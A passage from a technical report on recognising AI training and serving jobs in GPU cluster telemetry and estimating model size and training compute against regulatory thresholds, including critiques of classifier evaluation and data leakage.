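| XGBoost (boosted trees), covariances | Not tested | Not tested | 88.5 |
| LSTM | 82.6 | 92.1 | 90.8 |
| LSTM with convolutions, best version | 82.7 | 89.9 | 90.6 |

The winning method could not have recognized a network by the timing of its iterations, because shuffling the 540 readings in a window would leave the 28 covariances essentially unchanged. The covariances can reflect how far power swings but not how often. The LSTM could use the order of the readings but did no better overall. Its scores may also be slightly too high, because the researchers reported its best accuracy from any point in training.

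The variances of GPU utilization and power were among XGBoost's most useful inputs. The paper also lists the covariance between GPU and CPU utilization, but the challenge data contain no CPU readings, so "CPU" is probably a mistake for "memory".

### How the test data affect the score

MIT set a target of 95 percent accuracy when it announced the challenge. Even 93 percent is far better than guessing, since no variant accounts for more than about 7 percent of the jobs.

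The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it doesn't show which designs the classifiers confused. A confusion matrix, which counts how often a classifier mistook each class for each other class, would show this. If most errors were between two sizes of U-Net, the classifiers' accuracy at recognizing model families would be higher than the reported accuracy. But graph networks make up only 4 percent of the jobs, so a classifier could get all of them wrong and still be 96 percent accurate. Anyone with the released data could rerun the random forest and produce its confusion matrix.

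A bigger problem is that the researchers may have put series from the same job in both the training and test sets. They used 80 percent of the GPU series for training and 20 percent for testing, and they don't mention keeping each job's series together. The first-minute version has 18,238 series from at most 3,430 jobs, or more than five per job on average. If the split was random and a series from a five-GPU job was in the test set, there was a 99.8 percent chance that at least one of the job's other four series was in the training set.

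GPUs in a data-parallel job run the same program in step, so their readings are often nearly identical. Much of the test may therefore have measured whether a classifier could recognize a job it had already seen. Assigning each job entirely to either the training set or the test set would fix this, but the released data would need new splits.

The classifiers also cannot label a job "none of these". They would assign one of the 26 designs even to a job that trains a chatbot. A regulator would need a classifier that can reject unfamiliar jobs, and accuracy on the 26 classes doesn't measure that ability.

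### Using the whole job

Weiss, McDonald and colleagues appear to have the best published result on the MIT data, in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022). They divided each job's full series of readings into 100 or 1,000 equal segments, regardless of the job's length, and took the mean or standard deviation of each sensor in each segment. They also tried Fourier coefficients, which describe the series as a sum of regular waves, and kept the largest 100 or 1,000.

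The data were reduced with PCA and used to train an SVM, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a series the most common label among the training series closest to it. The best combination used means or standard deviations and scored above 95 percent. Fourier coefficients came a close second.

Weiss and colleagues describe this as an improvement of five percentage points over the best of their methods that used only part of each series, which reached 90 percent. They did not compare it with the earlier covariance method, which reached 93.0 percent. The improvement over that method is closer to two points.

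Accuracy was almost the same with 100 segments as with 1,000. In a one-hour job, each of 100 segments would last 36 seconds, which is longer than the 20 seconds between readings in ASI. Very frequent sampling may therefore be unnecessary for recognizing these designs, at least when a classifier uses data from the whole job.

This result shares some of the first one's weaknesses. Weiss and colleagues also split the data by GPU series, of which there were 19,481. Dividing every job into the same number of segments could also reveal how long a job ran, because loading the model and data takes up more of the segments in a short job. If the researchers tended to run some networks longer than others, a classifier could learn that habit. The method also works only after a job ends, and Weiss and colleagues left early classification for future work.

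### Why networks differ in telemetry

A network's design affects how much arithmetic, memory traffic and data preparation each iteration needs. Convolutional networks such as ResNet reuse the same parameters at many positions in an image, so they do a lot of arithmetic with relatively few parameters. U-Net also holds large intermediate images in memory until its later layers use them. BERT mostly multiplies large matrices, which GPUs do efficiently. Graph networks gather data about each node's neighbours from scattered memory locations, so their GPUs tend to spend more time waiting.

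The rhythm of the iterations differs too. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They could distinguish the forward pass, the backward pass and the parameter update. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the computing units are less active and power dips.

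The length of this dip relative to the rest of the iteration depends on the model and its settings. A larger batch lengthens the forward and backward passes, but the update still changes each parameter once, so updates take up a smaller share of the same model's training time.

Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. They tested it on language models that were not in its training data, a stricter test than the MIT challenge's. But it does not identify the model. A classifier that works on unfamiliar models has to rely on features that models share, so its success is not evidence that power readings can distinguish one language model from another.

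Data preparation can distinguish kinds of model when the GPU has to wait for it. CPUs usually have to decode and resize image files, while text needs much less work per iteration. The delay also depends on the storage and the number of CPU cores. If CPUs prepare the next batch while the GPU works on the current one, a network that needs 0.2 seconds of GPU time per batch is delayed when preparation takes longer than 0.2 seconds, while a network that needs 0.4 seconds is delayed only when preparation takes longer than 0.4 seconds.

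| Time CPUs need per batch | GPU utilization, network A | GPU utilization, network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 seconds | 50% | 100% |
| 0.8 seconds | 25% | 50% |

A utilization of 50 percent could come from either network, and with fast enough CPUs the two look the same. Batch size can also hide the difference between two designs. In the Philly researchers' test, doubling it raised ResNet-50's utilization by 13 percentage points, which could easily exceed that difference.

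The MIT labelled set probably understates this problem, because every job ran on the same type of GPU in the same cluster. The jobs also used public implementations, each with its own code for loading data, so a classifier that seems to recognize BERT may partly be recognizing BERT's loading code. Training a classifier on one implementation of a network and testing it on another would show how much this matters.

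### Model families in production

ASI's labels extend the comparison to models in service, where median SM utilization is 26 percent for Qwen, about 10 percent for click prediction and about 3 percent for BERT. A service's utilization depends heavily on how many requests each GPU receives, so these differences may not reliably identify the model. If utilization rose in proportion to traffic, a department that served the same BERT traffic from a tenth as many GPUs would raise BERT's utilization to about Qwen's level.

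Qwen's utilization is also not typical of generative models, because generative services as a group have lower utilization than click prediction. A rule that treated high utilization as a sign of a language model would therefore miss many of them.

The median click-prediction task requests more CPU cores and uses its GPU less than the median Qwen task, so a task that requests many cores and barely uses its GPU is more likely to be click prediction than Qwen. The reliability of that guess depends on how much the distributions overlap, which the medians do not show.

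The type of GPU may be a better clue within Alibaba than either measurement, judging by the breakdown that Li and colleagues give.

| GPU | Generative models, share of work | Recommendation models, share of work |
|---|---|---|
| A10 | 16% | 74% |
| L20 | 29% | 58% |
| H20 | 71% | 17% |
| A100 | 70% | 13% |
| H800 | 92% | 2% |

Guessing "recommendation" for the first two GPUs and "generative" for the others would be right for 58 to 92 percent of the work on each. A classifier that uses telemetry would have to beat this accuracy to show that telemetry helps. The guess depends on which GPUs Alibaba bought and how its departments matched models to hardware, so it might fail elsewhere.

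Job size and duration are weaker clues. Generative jobs requested a median of four GPUs, compared with two for all ASI jobs. Recommendation and vision tasks ran longer than generative ones, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the mix of job types. Recommendation and vision models mostly ran as continuous services, while generative models dominated the shorter batch inference. Comparing durations within each job type would remove most of this effect.

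PAI's older workloads had more distinctive patterns. For example, graph models used a lot of CPU to prepare data, and reinforcement learning ran many lightly loaded GPU instances. In 2020, someone at Alibaba who saw a task with a thousand such instances could reasonably have suspected reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning since 2020

The same pattern would not reliably identify reinforcement learning with today's language models. PAI's reinforcement learning jobs mostly ran their trials in simulators on CPUs. When a language model learns to solve mathematics problems, each trial is an answer that the model must generate, so the trials need GPUs.

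Generating answers takes about a quarter of the total computation if the model trains once on every token it generates, since generation uses about two FLOP per parameter per token and training uses about six. It usually takes more than a quarter of the time, because generation often waits for memory. Discarding some of the answers before training, or generating several and keeping the best, raises its share further.

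The GPU readings of such a job may alternate between a pattern like batch inference and a pattern like ordinary training. If an operator runs the two parts on separate groups of GPUs, one group may appear to be doing only inference. A classifier trained on PAI could miss both arrangements, because it would have learned to identify these jobs by their many small instances with little GPU use. Trials that run code or use other software still rely on CPUs, but a scheduler might record that work as a separate job with no GPU.

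### Profiling every kernel

More detailed measurements can reveal more about a model's design. Wave, a system by Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), uses Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for examining individual kernels, which can count the bytes a kernel loads and the arithmetic operations it performs. In a language model, both counts depend on the dimensions of the matrices, so they limit which designs could have produced them.

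The documentation for the code, sept-usc's *Wave*, describes checks on GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models. In one check, a provider claims to be running a model of at least a certain size, and the software searches for a smaller model that would fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails. A customer could use this to test whether a provider had substituted a cheaper model.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes Wave as separating families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy, using 24 counters for each kernel. This does not quite match the code's documentation, which describes experiments that test claims about size but none that identify a model's family. Those percentages probably shouldn't be read as how accurately Wave can identify an unknown model.

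The counters also make a program take 13 to 54 times as long to run, based on the overhead of 1,200 to 5,300 percent given in the same summary. No provider could run a busy service that way. A brief check is more realistic, since Wave's tests generate only two tokens, but it would show only what the GPU was running at that moment.

Physical sensors can avoid the slowdown. According to the same paper, Maia and colleagues (2022) recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Networks may therefore be hard to identify in the public traces because the readings are too coarse, rather than because no measurement could distinguish them. But a magnetic sensor has to be close to the cable, so using this method across a cluster would require a lot of new equipment.

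### Unauthorized work on shared clusters

Operators of shared clusters also want to know whether a user is running something the cluster's rules forbid, such as cryptocurrency mining on computers meant for research. This does not require identifying every model.

Earlier classifiers for research systems mostly sorted jobs into broad types. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* cites one by Bang, Kim and colleagues (2020), who grouped jobs at NERSC, a US government computing centre, into three classes by how they read and wrote data. Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues (2021) used patterns of power draw instead. An operator could use such groupings to spot a job that is unusual for its project, but not to tell whether the job is forbidden. That may depend on who is running it, so the operator also needs a record of what each user is allowed to run.

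Cryptocurrency mining is an easier target because few research projects have a legitimate reason to do it. Gangwal and colleagues (2019) trained random forests and SVMs on processors' performance counters to detect covert mining, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The operator knows in advance what mining looks like and can record examples of it.

Another approach is to learn only what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a detector to the current a GPU drew while idle or performing declared inference, with no examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows recorded during training. Unlike the MIT classifiers, it does not have to choose from a fixed list, because it counts an unfamiliar model as undeclared work whatever the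 model's design.

False alarms could still make the method hard to use. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but at that rate 1,000 GPUs would produce about 114 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine the method. An operator who replaced a served model would probably need to record the new one first, or the monitor might flag ordinary serving as a violation.

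## Estimating model size and training compute

After identifying a job as training, a regulator still needs to know how large the model is and how much computation the job performed. In a trace, the memory a job holds suggests the model's number of parameters, and the job's GPU-hours set an upper limit on its FLOP.

Model size and training compute are better estimated separately, because the size estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A common rule of thumb is to train a language model on 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model of $N$ parameters then takes $6 \times N \times 20N = 120N^2$ FLOP, so an estimate of $N$ that is eight times too high would make the compute estimate 64 times too high.

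### From memory to parameters

Developers usually train large models in mixed precision, doing most of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers but keeping some values in 32 bits. With the Adam optimizer, this takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, according to *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*. Two bytes hold the parameter, two hold its gradient, and 12 hold the optimizer state, typically a 32-bit copy of the parameter and two running averages based on its gradients. Inference needs only the parameter, which takes two bytes in a 16-bit format.

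Suppose a job uses 40 GB of memory on one GPU. Dividing by 16 bytes per parameter gives 2.5 billion parameters if the job is training, and dividing by 2 bytes gives 20 billion if it is serving. The two estimates differ eightfold, and most traces don't show whether a job is training or serving.

Both figures are too high, because other data also take up memory. In training, these data are mainly activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass stores for the backward pass. If activations filled half of the 40 GB, the model would have only 1.25 billion parameters. When a language model serves users, the other data are mainly the cache for past tokens, which grows with the number and length of the conversations.

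Activation memory depends on the training software as well as the model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's older software used substantially more of it than the newer version did for the same 123-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs. The older version also assigned different layers of the model to different GPUs, and activation memory varied with a GPU's place in the sequence, so a reading from one GPU would not have been representative of the rest.

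### Models spread over several GPUs

A 123-billion-parameter model needs about 1,970 GB for its parameters, gradients and Adam records, roughly the combined memory of 25 A100s with 80 GB each. Developers therefore shard large models, storing different parts on different GPUs. If the laboratory had spread this data evenly across its 2,048 GPUs, each would have held less than 1 GB. If it had kept a full copy in each group of 64 GPUs, each GPU would have held about 31 GB.

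Adding up the memory of all the GPUs in a job isn't enough to estimate the model's size, because the GPUs may hold copies of the same model. The table shows the largest model that would fit in a job with eight GPUs and 40 GB in use on each, ignoring activations and caches.

| Arrangement | Training | 16-bit serving |
|---|---|---|
| Each GPU holds a full copy | 2.5 billion | 20 billion |
| The eight GPUs share one copy | 20 billion | 160 billion |

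None of the six main traces records how a job divided its model across GPUs. Heavy traffic between GPUs is not enough to establish sharding, because GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model also exchange gradients during training.

### Memory that software reserves in advance

Monitoring tools count all the memory that a program holds, including memory it has reserved but isn't using. PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, keeps blocks of memory it has finished with so that it can reuse them quickly. Serving software often reserves most of a GPU's free memory for the cache at startup, so its memory reading can be the same whether it has no users or thousands.

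Estimating model size from GPU memory use can produce large errors. The generative services in ASI used 94 percent of their GPU memory. Li and colleagues tested Qwen models on the H20, a GPU with 96 GB of memory, running an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU and a 32-billion-parameter model on eight. If those GPUs had also been 94 percent full, the rule of two bytes per parameter would have given estimates of 45 billion and 361 billion parameters, the second more than 11 times too high.

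Always guessing that a model has up to 30 billion parameters might do better than a guess based on memory. In one month of Qwen serving on ASI, that guess would have been right for 60.9 percent of the GPU-hours. Models of 30 to 100 billion parameters accounted for 35.0 percent, and larger ones for 4.1 percent.

Even predicting memory from a known model is difficult. *xMem* (2025) does this for training jobs by analysing a run on a CPU and then simulating how PyTorch would reserve and release GPU memory. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (2026) found that Horus, a simpler method that uses a formula, consistently overestimated the memory that simple networks needed. Another simpler method, the learned estimator GPUMemNet, did poorly on a model resembling GPT-2 because GPUMemNet's training data lacked one of the model's layer types. All these tools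 start with the model's design, but someone with only a trace doesn't have it and has to work backwards.

### Quantization, adapters and experts

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, so the same memory holds a larger model. Developers often quantize a finished model to make inference cheaper. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes in a study of how to measure training compute (part of its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) that some newer methods also quantize models during training. With those methods, the 16-byte rule would fail for training as well.

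Adapters bring the memory needed for training closer to that needed for serving. In LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set of added ones, called an adapter. Only the added parameters need gradients and Adam records. If the adapter has 1 percent as many parameters as the original model, the job needs about $2 + 0.01 \times 16 = 2.16$ bytes per original parameter.

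| Job on one GPU | Bytes per parameter | Largest model in 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Training all parameters with Adam | 16 | 2.5 billion |
| Training a 1 percent adapter | 2.16 | 18.5 billion |
| Serving, 16-bit | 2 | 20 billion |
| Serving, 8-bit | 1 | 40 billion |
| Serving, 4-bit | 0.5 | 80 billion |

ASI's "training" label doesn't settle which row applies, because Li and colleagues did not separate LoRA from fine-tuning that updates every parameter.

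Memory use is a less reliable guide to computation for mixture-of-experts models. Such a model usually keeps all its parameters in GPU memory but uses only some of them, called the active parameters, to process each token. Memory use therefore indicates the total number of parameters, while the FLOP per token depend on the number of active ones. If a model uses a tenth of its parameters for each token, a compute estimate based on the total would be about ten times too high.

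### Requested memory

Evidence from Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the US research centre NERSC, suggests that the type of GPU a user requested is a poor substitute for missing memory readings when estimating a model's size. Perlmutter has A100 GPUs with either 40 or 80 GB of memory. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* examined 2,947 jobs from March 2025 whose users had explicitly requested the 80 GB version. Even on the GPU that used the most memory in each job, 55 percent of the jobs peaked at half the capacity or less, and 12 percent stayed below a fifth. Only 20 percent reached 80 percent of capacity. The monitoring software took readings every ten seconds, so it may have missed some brief peaks.

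Memory use on the 40 GB version was similar in an earlier month. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 118,276 jobs from July 2024. About 37 percent never used more than 15 percent of GPU memory, or 6 GB, and only 16 percent ever reached three-quarters. The low-memory jobs also accounted for 37 percent of the node-hours, so they were not just short tests.

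Perlmutter runs a lot of scientific computing, so these percentages may not hold for AI companies. In Kalos, where pre-training used most of the GPU time, half of the GPUs had more than 60 of their 80 GB in use. A job still can't have held more in GPU memory than the capacity of the GPUs it requested, but the model may be many times smaller than that.

### An upper bound on compute

Estimating a job's computation from its hardware does not require knowing the model's size. If the job used $H$ GPU-hours, each GPU has a peak speed of $F$ FLOP per second, and the job achieved a fraction $u$ of that peak, then its computation was

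$$C = H \times 3600 \times F \times u.$$

Setting $u$ to 1 gives an upper limit on compute. For ASI's largest generative-AI job, this limit depends heavily on the GPU model, which Li and colleagues do not name. The table gives the limit for each chip, assuming the job used exactly 800,000 GPU-hours at the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Assumed GPU | Peak, teraFLOP per second | Ceiling, FLOP | At 40% of peak, FLOP |
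|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 989 | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| A100 | 312 | $9.0 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| XPU-A | 203 | $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| H20 | 148 | $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ |

The H800 figure is an assumption, based on the peak that *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) gives for the H100. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between GPUs but the same 16-bit peak.

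On H800s, the ceiling is 28 percent of the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP and about 3 percent of the $10^{26}$ threshold in California's law on frontier models. At 40 percent of peak speed, the job would have needed about 7 million GPU-hours to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, or 146 days on 2,000 H800s. Reaching $10^{26}$ in the same time would take 20,000 H800s.

The upper bound on the job's compute depends on its number format because, according to JRC, halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. If the job used 8-bit arithmetic on H800s, the upper bound would be $5.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, still below $10^{25}$. A safe upper bound has to assume the chip's peak rate for the fastest format the job could have used.

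The calculation also doesn't show that the job was training. Li and colleagues describe it only as a generative-AI job, so it could have been a large service. If it was fine-tuning, the model's total training compute would also include the compute used to produce the original model.

### The fraction of peak speed

The 40 percent figure is based on typical values of model FLOP utilization (MFU). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for language-model infrastructure, defines MFU as the FLOP per second used by the model's computation divided by the peak for all the chips. Pedersen and colleagues report that NVIDIA's engineers consider 35 to 50 percent healthy for training, but that the measured average across a group of the company's clusters was about 20 percent over two weeks. At 20 percent, the ASI job would come to $5.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on H800s.

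A developer's own MFU figure can be wrong too. For one NVIDIA training job on 288 GPUs, the software calculated an MFU of 54 percent, but hardware counters showed 26 percent. The software's formula for counting FLOP did not fit the model's unusual design.

Pedersen and colleagues estimate the fraction without access to the training code by multiplying tensor activity by the chip's clock speed as a share of its maximum. If the matrix units are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80 percent of its maximum, the estimate is 40 percent. Across 608 production training jobs, these estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the jobs' reported MFU. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the reported figures.

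The method counts everything the matrix units do, including work that MFU leaves out. When a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the blocks that the GPU processes, the software pads it with zeros, which adds an average of 2 to 3 percent to the count for large, well-aligned matrices. Recomputing activations to save memory can add much more. A job that repeated the whole forward pass would perform eight FLOP per parameter per token instead of six.

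Other counters are poor substitutes for tensor activity. On Acme's two clusters, median GPU utilization was 97 and 99 percent, so using it as $u$ would give an estimate close to the ceiling. SM activity would be more accurate, but it still counts units that are waiting for data. Li and colleagues do not report tensor activity for ASI, so estimating compute from that trace requires assuming a value for $u$.

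GPU-hours can also overstate how much compute a job used. Perlmutter assigns every job whole servers of four GPUs, and 12 percent of four-GPU jobs left three of the GPUs idle throughout. The compute ceiling calculated from GPU-hours is still valid for those jobs, but it is at least four times higher than necessary.

### Checking the result against the model

A second method counts the operations that the model requires. *CCL-Bench 1.0* applies the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token to the active parameters only. It also excludes the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and adds a term for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another:

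$$f = 6(N_{\text{act}} - N_{\text{emb}}) + 12LHQS.$$

Here $N_{\text{act}}$ is the number of active parameters, $N_{\text{emb}}$ the number excluded, $L$ the number of layers, $H$ the number of attention heads per layer, $Q$ the size of each head and $S$ the length of the text in tokens. The total training compute is $f$ times the number of training tokens. For fine-tuning with frozen parameters, JRC counts four FLOP per frozen parameter instead of six, because the job doesn't compute gradients for them.

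JRC compared this method with the hardware-based one on 23 pairs of estimates. The two estimates in a pair differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. That is close enough to tell $10^{24}$ from $10^{25}$, but not to decide a case near a threshold. JRC suggests that developers report both estimates, since a large gap could reveal an error or omitted computation.

Public traces support only the hardware-based method. PAI records how long an iteration took for some jobs, but not how many tokens it processed. *CCL-Bench 1.0* gets the missing details from a "workload card" that lists the batch size, text length and model design. A regulator could ask developers for a similar card and compare the compute calculated from it with the maximum implied by GPU-hours.

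### Most computation comes from few jobs

Estimating compute for every job is rarely necessary, because on many clusters a small share of jobs uses most of the GPU time. The Helios figures come from Hu and colleagues, and the Perlmutter figures come from Sencan and colleagues.

| Cluster | Type of job | Share of jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalos (Acme) | Pre-training | 3.2% | 94.0% |
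| Seren (Acme) | Pre-training | 0.9% | 69.5% |
| Helios | 8 GPUs or more | Under 10% | About 60% |
| Perlmutter, July 2024 | Over 12 hours | 2.6% | 27.1% |

In Kalos, jobs on at least 256 GPUs used more than 96 percent of the GPU time, so a regulator could ignore all smaller jobs and miss little of the computation. The same cutoff would miss most of the GPU time in PAI, where single-GPU jobs alone used over 68 percent.

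The ceiling can also exclude jobs more generally. A job that used fewer than 28,000 GPU-hours on H800s can't have performed more than $10^{23}$ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 1 percent of the EU threshold of $10^{25}$. Most jobs are far smaller. Two GPUs running for five hours, the median values in ASI, could perform at most $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP on H800s, and it would take about 280,000 such jobs to reach the threshold.

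### Adding up the jobs behind one model

Setting small jobs aside is safe only if they aren't part of a larger run. Ordinary cluster rules can split a run into several jobs even when nobody is trying to hide it. For example, Perlmutter's queues stop jobs after 48 hours. The largest ASI job would have lasted about 400 hours on 2,000 GPUs, so that limit would have split it into at least nine jobs.

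Restarts also make the total too high. Suppose a run fails after 10,000 iterations and engineers resume it from a copy saved at 9,000. If the second job continues to 20,000, the two jobs together perform 21,000 iterations, 5 percent more than the finished model needed. Shanghai AI Laboratory's internal logs recorded the first and last iteration of each submission, which would make this overlap easy to subtract, but the public job table doesn't include those numbers.

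The pieces of a run are harder to link when their names, users or GPU counts change. This can happen because another engineer takes over the run, but a developer could also change them deliberately. Similar start times and hardware may suggest that jobs belong to the same run, but they could also come from separate runs, since a laboratory often trains several related models at once.

Knowing each job's type also doesn't determine which jobs to include in a model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines count synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as well as pre-training, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Synthetic data generation would normally appear in a trace as offline inference. But JRC recommends excluding experiments that did not contribute to the final model's parameters, although a trace would show them as training.

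Inference can even make up nearly all of the computation that counts toward training compute. JRC's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about $5.4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP, while training on that move took about $10^{11}$ FLOP. JRC would count both, because the moves depended on the model's current state and had little value for training another model. Counting only the training step would miss 99.8 percent of the computation.

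A job's compute may also be a poor guide to the model being trained. One stage of fine-tuning for Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI, took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP by JRC's estimate. Training the original model had taken $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A trace of the fine-tuning alone would suggest a small project, even though the model's training compute was well above the EU threshold.

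Adding up everything an organization ran on a cluster avoids the splitting problem. Over six months, a department with fewer than about 640 H800s could not have reached $10^{25}$ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, however it named or divided its jobs. With 8-bit arithmetic, the threshold would be about 320. This approach can rule out large runs but can't show that one took place, since a department with 1,000 H800s would exceed either threshold even if it trained only small models. It also misses any computation on other clusters.

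## Testing a classifier on new hardware, clusters and years

A regulator would use a classifier on jobs, GPUs and clusters that were not in its training data. Researchers usually estimate accuracy by setting aside some of the jobs in their own dataset, often a random fifth, and testing the classifier on those jobs. The estimate is too high if these jobs resemble the training data more closely than the regulator's jobs will.

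### How a random split inflates a score

Most classifiers work on short windows of readings, so one job supplies many examples. A two-hour job cut into 30-second windows gives 240. If a researcher randomly assigns a fifth of all windows to the test set, about 48 of the job's windows land there and the other 192 are used for training. Windows from the same job tend to look alike, so a classifier can score well by recognizing the job and repeating its label. This may have happened in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*.

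If someone labelled each job "training" or "serving" by tossing a coin, a nearest-neighbour classifier could still score close to 100 percent on randomly split windows, because the most similar window in the training set would usually come from the same job. If all of a job's windows went into either the training set or the test set, the classifier would score about 50 percent. Researchers can check their own data by shuffling the labels between jobs and seeing whether the score falls to chance.

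Work on other sensor data suggests how large the effect might be. *CoupleFlow* (2026) covers methods that use brain signals to tell which voice a person is listening to. Putting windows from the same recording in both the training and test sets raised accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points. When the sets shared stories but not recordings, accuracy rose by at most 2 points.

Exact copies of training data in the test set cause the same problem. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) audits the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 datasets for testing time-series classifiers, and finds that in 41 of them the test set is not independent of the training set. In one dataset, 67 of the 180 test series are identical to training series.

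To prevent this, researchers need to keep each whole job in one set and split the data before they scale the readings or choose features. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists skipping either step among the recognized ways that test data can leak into training.

### Repeated jobs and heavy users

On a cluster such as PAI, where most tasks ran repeatedly, splitting by job can put runs of the same task in both the training and test sets. Researchers can use PAI's group tag to keep the repeats together. Without such a tag, they can keep one run of each program. *Minos* (2026), which groups GPU programs by their power use and performance, keeps only each program's largest input. It then holds out one program at a time, so a program can't match another version of itself.

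A few heavy users can also dominate a trace. Kuchnik, Park and colleagues (2019), in *This is why ML-driven cluster scheduling remains widely impractical*, studied three clusters where the ten busiest users submitted between 45 and 79 percent of the jobs. They found that removing the jobs of fewer than 4 percent of users could halve the performance of a model that predicted how long jobs would run. New users kept arriving at a steady rate for years, so a deployed classifier would regularly have to classify jobs from users who were not in its training data.

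A classifier of job types could have the same weakness. If one busy team always trained on 64 GPUs, the classifier might learn to treat 64 GPUs as a sign of training. Holding out that team's jobs would expose the error.

| Held out of the training data | Error that the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Whole jobs | Recognizing a job from its other windows |
| All runs of a program | Recognizing a job that has run before |
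| Users or teams | Learning one team's habits |
| Kinds of model | Assuming that every recommendation model is serving |
| GPU types | Treating one chip's normal power draw as a sign of training |
| Clusters | Relying on local prices, queues or monitoring software |
| Later months | Relying on software and models that go out of use |

Tests often hold out only one factor at a time. *WattGPU* (2026) predicts the power use and speed of language models on different GPUs. Its three tests cover new pairings of familiar models and GPUs, a new GPU, and a new model, but not a new model on a new GPU, which a regulator could easily encounter.

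Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained classifiers to recognize places in a mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a random split gave a score 0.14 higher than tests on new phones and 0.41 higher than tests on new people. To test several changes at once, they returned after 34 months with a newer phone, carried by someone whose recordings they had not used for training.

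They also trained the same design 299 times, because random choices during training make each result different. On the return visit, 95 percent of the classifiers had a precision of at least 0.39, about 16 times the chance level. This minimum is a better guide than the average for someone who will use only one classifier, because in another of their experiments the average looked good although some classifiers did worse than chance.

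### Testing on later months

A classifier can quickly lose accuracy on jobs that run after its training data was collected. In *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, Karimi, Sattar and colleagues classified jobs on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, by the pattern of their power draw. Accuracy was 86 to 93 percent, depending on the number of classes, when the training and test jobs came from the same year. The table shows accuracy when they trained on earlier months and tested on later ones.

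| Training period | Next week | Next month | Next three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 3 months | 79% | 81% | 66% |
| 6 months | 90% | 82% | 64% |
| 9 months | 87% | 92% | 49% |

These figures count only jobs from classes in the classifier's training data, so new classes don't explain the decline. A longer history didn't help over three months, though it also gave the classifier more classes to choose from. The 49 percent is less certain than the other results because the data cover only one year, which left just one three-month period to test after nine months of training.

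Over time, training and serving may be easier to tell apart than Summit's 119 classes, because they differ in the computation itself, which changes more slowly than the popularity of particular programs. A program created the Summit classes by grouping jobs with similar power patterns. Nobody had confirmed that the jobs in a group ran the same software, so an error means only that the classifier disagreed with the grouping.

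Accuracy can also vary from day to day. In the clusters that Kuchnik and colleagues studied, the average error in predicted duration varied more than 40-fold between days. A test over several months should therefore report results by day or week as well as overall.

### What changed between PAI and ASI

The table compares Alibaba's two clusters using figures from Li and colleagues and Weng and colleagues.

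| | PAI, 2020 | ASI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 23 minutes | 5 hours |
| Mean GPUs requested | 2.6 | 11 |
| Median GPUs requested | 1 | 2 |
| Jobs or tasks that named a GPU model | 6% | Over 99% |
| Tasks that requested a fraction of a GPU | 81% | 15% |
| Share of requested GPUs that went to those tasks | 45% | 2% |

Li and colleagues attribute the longer durations to continuous services and large training jobs, and the larger requests partly to generative models. Users now choose a GPU model to match the work and control costs. They rarely share GPUs, because jobs on the same GPU interfere with each other and generative models need most of its memory.

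Time doesn't account for all of the change, because PAI and ASI are separate platforms with different users. The PAI duration is also for single instances, while the ASI duration is for whole jobs. The cause makes little difference to someone moving a classifier from one platform to the other.

Several rules that a classifier might learn from PAI would fail on ASI:

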